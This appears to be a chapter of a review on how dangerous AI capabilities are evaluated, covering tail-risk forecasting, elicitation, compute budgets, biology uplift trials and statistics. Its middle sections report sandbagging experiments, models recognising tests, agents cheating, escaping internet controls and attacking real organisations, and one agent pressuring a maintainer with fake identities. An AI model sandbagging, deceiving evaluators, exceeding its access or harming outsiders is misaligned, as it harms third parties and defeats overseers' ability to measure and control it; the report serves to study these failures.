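Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

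A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a clean test result alone gives no forecast. The method's assumptions raise bigger doubts. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. The test queries also came from the same source as the deployment queries, whereas real attackers change their approach. No forecast covered a deployment more than about a thousand times larger than the test, although a popular model may answer billions of queries.

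Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that the line may curve beyond the range of the test, and that the test may contain no examples of some rare, especially risky type of prompt. Curve-fitting can't account for a type of prompt that isn't in the data. Their solution is to train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This worked in their experiments, but it changes the system that testers were supposed to measure.

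Other researchers have looked for ways to measure the small probabilities that such forecasts need with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sample from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each response. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original repeatedly, but it requires access to the model's weights. They also showed that asking each question only once can be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Harmless-looking changes of wording could raise or lower the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one phrasing is a poor guide to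 another. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for an altered model by repeatedly shifting sampling towards half-written responses that look likely to turn out badly.

Every such probability depends on the mix of prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use artificially generated prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, and they warn that their results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for predicting how often a behavior will occur in real use.

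Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI have tried to get the mix right by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), they took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply and counted the misbehaviour. After release, they compared these predictions with the model's actual behaviour. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on the categories that both covered.

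The researchers also registered a hypothesis that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but the results didn't support it. They fixed the predictions before looking at the real rates, though after GPT-5.4's release and an update to their method. The worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real figure was 35. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between the simulated and real software, which they think they can fix. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

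### Base rates

A facial recognition system can be wrong about very few of the people it scans and still be wrong in most of its alerts. Suppose 10,000 people pass a police camera and 5 of them are on the system's watchlist. It detects 90% of people on the watchlist and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | People | Alerts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wanted | 5 | 4.5 |
| Not wanted | 9,995 | 10.0 |
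| Total | 10,000 | 14.5 |

On average, 4.5 of the 14.5 alerts are right, or about 31%. That percentage depends heavily on the base rate, here the share of passers-by who are wanted. It would be 82% if 50 of the 10,000 passers-by were wanted, and 8% if only one was.

A trial with volunteers can therefore make alerts look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use. If half the people walking past are volunteers on the watchlist, 99.9% of the alerts will be right, even though the software is the same. Testers should report the detection rate and the false alert rate separately, so that police can calculate what share of alerts would be right on their own streets. The base rate also matters when interpreting the alert figures from London.

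Small trials are particularly bad at measuring the false alert rate, which matters most when few people are wanted. If 300 people who aren't on the watchlist walk past without a false alert, the upper bound on the rate is 1%. At that rate, the system would wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,995 people, and only 4% of alerts would be right. So the police can't tell from the trial whether nearly all of their alerts will be right or nearly all of them wrong. They would need about 3,000 different people to walk past without a false alert to lower the bound to 0.1%.

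### What a pilot is good for

A pilot is a small trial that researchers run to prepare for a larger one. It is good at finding common problems. If a fault in the instructions would confuse one person in five, a pilot with ten people has an 89% chance of revealing it. For example, the Los Alamos pilot, which had ten participants, showed that its task was too easy.

Pilots are much worse at measuring how large an effect is. Four of the five Los Alamos participants without AI succeeded on the first day, which gives an interval of about 38% to 96% for the true success rate. Researchers who planned a larger trial around the observed 80% could easily recruit far too few or far too many people. It is safer to plan around the smallest effect that would change the decision, and to use the pilot to check how long the task takes, how many people drop out and whether graders agree.

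*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, suggests that small safety studies with no harmful events report the range of harm rates that remain possible. An AI developer could do the same after a pilot with eight people, and the 31% upper bound would make it difficult to present the result as reassuring.

A small trial can still settle some questions. If a model raised the success rate from 10% to 60%, a trial with fewer than 20 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If experts think a task is impossible for novices, one novice who completes it with a model's help, under proper observation, is enough to prove them wrong.

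## Getting a model to show what it can do

A low score may be due to a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time rather than a weak model. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises the checklist it uses for this. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computing power. A careless test could therefore miss an improvement that would otherwise take a far larger training run.

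### Prompts, tools and scaffolds

The easiest step is to improve the prompt, for example by asking the model to plan first or to split the task into parts. Practical tasks also need tools. Without a command line, a model can only describe how to search a computer for a file, so a hacking test would mostly measure what it can recite.

Agents also need a scaffold, which is software that passes the results of each action back to the model and prompts it to continue or check its work. On a long task, the record of past actions grows longer than the model can read at once. A good scaffold replaces the older part with a summary so the model can keep going. Testers can also have several copies of the model criticise one another's work.

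In its checklist, the institute asks researchers to run a pilot, set a baseline and fix obvious failures before they trust a score. They also record what didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

How much effort to put into drawing out a model's capabilities depends on the threat model. A government's hackers can build an elaborate scaffold and pay for a great deal of computing, while a lone beginner may just type questions into a chat window. Some participants in biology trials have got much less help from a model than it could give.

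### How much computing to allow

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Testers usually cap the number of tokens per attempt to save money. Until late 2025, the cap made little difference in hacking tests, because models soon got stuck and extra tokens didn't help.

That had changed by March 2026, when AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with Irregular in which recent models made good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of the institute's tasks could be solved only with a budget of between 10 and 50 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. That is little for an attacker, but testers have to pay for many attempts at many tasks.

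Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the token budget. In the institute's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the gains were steady, that model would gain just over 5 points per doubling, reaching about 17% at 10 million tokens and 23% at 20 million. If testers had registered 20% as their criterion for concern, the model would fall below it with a budget of 10 million tokens and exceed it with 20 million. Testers should therefore register the budget along with the criterion.

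A token cap limits performance most on the longest tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into The Last Ones, one of the institute's simulated company networks, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

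The institute also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the leading models' horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so progress over the past year looks about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

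Extra compute doesn't always help. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models use much more compute than testers usually allow.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
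| TerminalBench | Software | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied a lot between models. The usual token limits in software were already generous, so the small gains there don't show that tokens are unimportant. HealthBench gives stronger evidence that extra tokens don't help much on some tasks, since a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference.

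AISI's explanation is that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, a small computing budget is more likely to hide a model's ability in a hacking test than in a test of laboratory advice, since a model can try out an attack on a computer but can't grow a virus to check its advice. The results for Humanity's Last Exam complicate this a little, because scores rose by 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were correct, but still rose by 8.3 points when they weren't.

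For these scores, McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the best one. That is fair for hacking, because an attacker can see when a break-in works, but it makes the model look better than it is on questions where the user couldn't pick out the right answer. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the results on most benchmarks.

METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a plain score is fine if spending more barely changes it, but that otherwise the measure has to account for the spending. For the same reason, Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that developers' safety policies should use curves of performance against compute. Such curves are expensive to produce. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* found that 20 runs cut off at a million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models,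 but that it was hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short runs can help testers decide where to spend more, but they can't yet replace long ones.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. So:

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

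Claude Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). If the true success rate is 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. But with only ten attempts, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 11% to 60%, so the chance of at least one success in five could be anywhere from 43% to 99%.

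| Success rate per try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 100 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The formula works for a single task but can badly mislead testers who apply it to an average over many tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts on a benchmark. If every task has a 10% success rate, the model will solve about 65% of the tasks when given ten tries at each. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, ten tries will still solve only 10%. Testers need the results for each task to know which case they have.

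Repeated attempts are also less useful when failing is risky or takes a long time. A failed break-in may alert the defenders, and a failed laboratory experiment may take weeks. Evaluators can account for the money spent on failures by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. At $10 an attempt and a 30% success rate, each success costs about $33.

AISI and Irregular found that this figure first falls as the token limit rises, then climbs because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. They suggest using the low point to choose a budget. That budget gives the best value for money, but an attacker who needs only one success might pay more, so a test of the model's upper limit should use a larger one.

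Testers can also use a fixed budget for one long attempt or split it among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that short attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model has to build on its earlier work in a computer environment.

### Further training and versions that don't refuse

Testers can train a model further on examples of the task, which is called fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights can do this, so testers of an open model should assume that somebody will. For a closed model, fine-tuning shows what someone who stole the weights could get the model to do.

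Most scoring methods count a refusal as a failure. A model that refuses half the questions and answers the others correctly would score 50% because of its safeguards, so the score would be a poor measure of its knowledge. Evaluators therefore ask developers for a version without refusal training and with any separate filters switched off.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, warn that training that removes only open refusals could leave a model that answers every question but does worse than it can. Testers would easily notice refusals in a transcript, but an answer below the model's ability looks like an ordinary mistake.

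### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is in a test, and test environments contain plenty of clues. In April 2026, AISI reported on an open-source agent it had put in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows what an agent can find out, but not that it would behave differently as a result.

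Testers cannot easily tell how common evaluation awareness is, because they mostly see it when a model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested, as Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 often did. Counting such remarks gives a minimum. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the related point that a model is easier to monitor for cheating when it writes out its intention to cheat.

A product that can detect a test may behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did. In 2015 American regulators revealed that the cars' software detected official emissions tests, partly from how the steering wheel moved, and fully switched on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

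Volkswagen's engineers wrote that behaviour into the software on purpose, and an inspector with the code could have found it. A language model might learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it, and nobody could find it just by reading the weights. Testers of dangerous capabilities also lack a safe equivalent of the road test.

### Sandbagging

A model that deliberately underperforms in a test is sandbagging. To find out whether testers would notice, Taylor and colleagues at AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI set two teams against each other. One team prepared five models. It trained two to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, so that the researchers could confirm the ability was still there. The other three did not sandbag, but some had odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

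The second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it found the sandbagger it had missed but still got three of the five wrong, the same score it would have got by labelling every model a sandbagger.

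Restoring the hidden ability was much easier than detecting that it was hidden. Training on a single correct example from the test brought both sandbaggers back to full performance. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for a dangerous capability evaluation, because testers want to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score.

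The example had to come from a test on which the model was sandbagging, since training on other tasks didn't work. That could be a problem for the most dangerous tasks, because testers may have no correct example they can safely use. The investigators also got their examples from a stronger model, which testers of the world's strongest model won't have. Taylor and colleagues add that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons.

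The experiment used five models and one team of investigators, so it can't give a reliable detection rate. It also doesn't measure how often ordinary models sandbag. Taylor and colleagues say that leading models already have many of the abilities needed to sandbag, but think that current ones would probably struggle to hide it from basic monitoring. The two models deliberately trained to sandbag are closest to the Volkswagen case, in which a dishonest company built the deception.

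Models can also score higher than their abilities warrant by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. The public also learned that month that some agents had looked for shortcuts outside the test.

### Tests that reached real people and systems

To measure what an attacker could do with a model, testers want to give it an attacker's resources, including internet access, and switch off its filters. These conditions also make an accident more likely and more serious.

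OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the company's hacking evaluations in July, its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the models were taking a public benchmark called ExploitGym and had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions.

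The news led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet while using an outside firm's test environment and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's count of six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate is low, but the earliest case dated from April and Anthropic found it only through this review.

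The outside firm was Irregular. A configuration mistake had left the environment connected to the internet, although the prompt told Claude that it wasn't. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) compares how three models reacted to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised real systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that it would be carrying out a real attack, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research prototype concluded that the target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. OpenAI found a similar case in Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which mistook a real website for part of the exercise and broke into it, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

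Testers usually worry about evaluation awareness because a model might behave well only during tests, but in this case a model did harm because it wrongly thought it was in a test.

The British institute, AISI, also had an incident, but its agents hadn't escaped from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately allowed agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

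Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. That doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes overstepped when they had everything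 they needed. The institute hadn't told them to leave real people alone because it hadn't thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. It still doesn't know when the agents understood that their actions were real.

### What testers changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations, then announced on 1 October in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume after three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in its hacking tests. The institute also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, which should make the scores more reliable and the tests safer.

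OpenAI went further after another escape in September, this time during training. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluation too. Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

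Complete isolation is difficult because the test computers still need outside connections for jobs such as logging and checking passwords. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI had its own agents attack those connections, they found weaknesses in almost every one. The company fixed the weaknesses and says it no longer relies on sandboxes alone.

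OpenAI's second line of defence is monitoring. It replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI had built the system with that incident in mind. The September escape is better evidence. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later.

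These restrictions make a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe, because a real attacker doesn't face them. An agent with a stored copy of the web can read documentation, but it can't register an account, contact a stranger or download a tool that the testers didn't think to include. Testers can restore some realism by simulating the missing websites and people. AISI did this in September and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks through shared software more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulation put no outsiders at risk, but a model that recognises a simulation may behave better or worse there than it would on the real internet.

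## Trials of how much AI helps people do biology

In biology, a person usually has to carry out what the model suggests, so the trials test people as well as models. Most early trials asked participants only for written work. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, had small teams plan biological attacks with and without a language model, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same year, OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. For accuracy, experts with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points out of 10 higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was significant. In 2025 Anthropic ran trials with about 8 to 10 people when it tested Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and the results contributed to its decision to give Claude Opus 4 stronger protections.

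### Ten people at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos pilot moved the work into a laboratory. Romero-Severson and colleagues split the task of getting bacteria to make proinsulin into three one-day stages. Participants worked separately while staff watched. The five with ChatGPT used the o1 version, and the researchers encouraged them to use its "deep research" mode, which searches the web and writes a long report.

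Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished all three stages at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance could easily have produced this gap of 60% to 20%. If ChatGPT made no difference, the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in. There are 210 ways to choose 4 people out of 10, and in 55 of them at least three are in the ChatGPT group. Chance alone would therefore give a gap at least this large, in this direction, 26% of the time.

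The gap shrinks if finishing requires making the product, proinsulin. The researchers found it in samples from two of the three finishers with ChatGPT and from the one finisher without it. If ChatGPT had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour half of the time. The results are consistent with AI improving people's skills, as Romero-Severson and colleagues say, but they are just as consistent with no effect.

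### Eight weeks with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions from June to August 2025. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

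All participants had safety training and four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in. They then got a stocked laboratory and a list of goals without instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The main outcome was whether a person completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial also included a warm-up task in measuring small amounts of liquid and a final task in measuring genetic material.

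Participants knew whether they had AI, but hardly anyone else did. An independent statistician randomly assigned participants to the two groups, using a public source of random numbers at times registered in advance so that outsiders could check the assignment. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes. Two couriers who had no part in the design, scoring or analysis collected the samples, and staff scored both groups' samples mixed together. Blinding matters less when a machine measures the result than when a person judges it, but it also protected decisions about how to handle problems with the plan from bias.

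Active Site registered its plan for the trial before it began, but problems led the researchers to relax three of the requirements. On the second day, so many participants were failing the warm-up, which they had to pass before moving on, that the researchers lowered the pass mark. They also reduced the amount of DNA that participants had to produce, before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial ended, they cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little starting material to reach it. They matched the new figure to what their own staff could achieve.

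The researchers changed the success criterion after the data were in, which would normally be a serious problem, but they still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't choose a change that favoured one of them. They registered the full statistical plan at about the same stage, after the trial had started but before they learned the groups. In it, they replaced the original statistical test with one that works better when successes are rare.

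### What the trial found

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table compares these results with the success rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial. The results for individual tasks are from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial.

| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
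| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

At the assumed success rates, about 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power. But the pilot work behind those rates badly underestimated how hard two of the tasks were, and so few people succeeded that the trial lost most of its power. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Detecting a doubling of the success rate with the planned power would have required roughly 350 people in each group.

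The main result is therefore weak evidence about whether AI helped. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. The trial is, however, evidence against the very large effect that some people feared.

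The AI group's largest advantage over the control group was in growing cells, which it also did about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), but was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025). I would not rely on the second result, because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks and used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and needs weaker evidence to find one.

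After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they hadn't registered. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. This estimate is probably the most useful number from the trial, but it is an average, and the ratio can vary a lot between tasks. In the control group, 78% of people passed the warm-up, so AI could not have multiplied that rate by more than 1.28.

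Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people have to do the steps in order. A group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps, even if AI helps only at the beginning. Getting more people started could still matter in a real attack, because attackers would have more than eight weeks to finish.

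The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants didn't have to buy equipment or find materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of using the product of one in the next. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that AI could do, particularly as models improve and people get better at using them.

### What forecasters had expected

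The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the answers of biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The figures below are medians.

| Who | Internet only | With AI |
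| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Like Active Site's planners, the forecasters as a whole expected AI to roughly double the success rate. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated how well novices would do. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but a group of 17 is too small to say much about virologists in general.

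The institute also asked people to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A change of that size seems about right, since the results surprised people but the trial had little statistical power.

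Their predictions for a repeat of the trial are harder to defend. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Half of the forecasters chose a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, which is remarkably close agreement given that the 2025 figure rests on four people and has a 95% interval from about 2% to 13%. Parry and colleagues point out that models' benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. The forecasters, who guessed too high the first time, may therefore be guessing too low for the repeat.

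### A much larger effect on written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on tasks done entirely on a computer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study, by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, used eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI could switch between several models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

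The interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be one too. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the odds rose from about 0.053 (0.05/0.95) to at least 0.205 (0.17/0.83), a ratio of about 3.9. Rounding could account for the gap between that and 4.16. People with AI were about three and a half times as accurate, which is still a large effect.

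However, it rests on few people. Ten participants without science backgrounds answered the shorter questions over two months. They gave nearly 400 answers in total, if every question got its planned number. Another 47 people with scientific and programming backgrounds did the long tasks, usually one each.

The study randomly assigned the 47 to AI or no AI. The other ten alternated between the two in a fixed order, so each person was compared with themselves. This removes differences in ability between groups, but anything they learned with AI might have helped them on later questions without it. If so, the study would understate the effect. A different ten people might also have gained much more or much less, and giving the same people more questions would not reduce that uncertainty.

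On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices without it 5.1% and expert virologists 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues say that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and the novices had up to 90. This difference might well explain why novices with AI beat the experts, but not why they beat the novices without AI, who had the same time limit.

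AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long exercise in planning virology work. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, which may have removed most of AI's advantage. They had also accidentally left part of the task out of the instructions.

### Why the two results differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The obvious reason is that a model's answer can be the finished product in a written test, while in a laboratory someone has to carry it out by hand. Zhang and colleagues found signs that participants in their written test often handed in text the model had written. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single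 AI model, probably because it is easier to learn a laboratory technique by watching someone do it.

But physical work can't be the whole explanation. The AI group did slightly worse than the control group at assembling DNA, a task that depends heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials. Models often got these wrong. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, even though that takes careful handling. And the exercise on which Scale AI and SecureBio found no benefit involved no laboratory work.

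Participants' skill in using the models may also have differed between the studies. Some participants in the computer study had experience in testing language models or writing prompts. Active Site's participants had their four hours of training, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is some evidence that using AI more would not have helped them, but weaker evidence about whether using it more skilfully would have.

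Even the participants in the computer study often scored lower with the models' help than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, for instance, people with AI scored 25%, while models alone scored 49%. So users' weak skills can reduce the benefit of AI and still leave a large one, as long as the model is good at the task.

The choice of tasks probably matters a great deal. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out questions that a web search can answer, so people with only the internet were bound to struggle. Leading models were also already known to do well on it, so it would have been surprising if AI had not helped. Active Site chose common laboratory techniques, which are covered by many videos and manuals on the internet.

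Neither study gave the same people both written and physical tasks, so it is unclear how much each explanation contributes. It would be useful to give participants in a laboratory trial a written test on the same techniques. If AI improved their answers but not their experiments, the problem would be putting knowledge into practice.

### Trials in 2026 model reports

Anthropic's recent trials test biologists with PhDs instead of novices. In a trial it reported in April 2026, the biologists had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for making a known virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would consider the result notable if participants with access to the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures.

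The 12 people with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which was significantly better than the six people with only the internet but still far from the target. Ten people with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, and ten with the still earlier Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6. A newer model probably didn't make biologists perform worse, since the groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three.

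Anthropic's criterion is less cautious than it looks. If each of the 18 critical failures had an independent 10% chance of occurring, procedures would average 1.8 failures, which is Anthropic's threshold, and 15% of them (0.9¹⁸) would have none. So the threshold might be reached only once about one in seven biologists could write a procedure without a critical failure. The best procedure written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, the same as the best with Opus 4.6.

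In another trial, ten biologists with PhDs used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Here a single plan would have been enough for concern if graders judged it credible and much improved by the model. No plan met that standard, though with only ten people the true rate of such plans could be as high as 26%. The trial had no control group, so graders had to judge how much the model had contributed.

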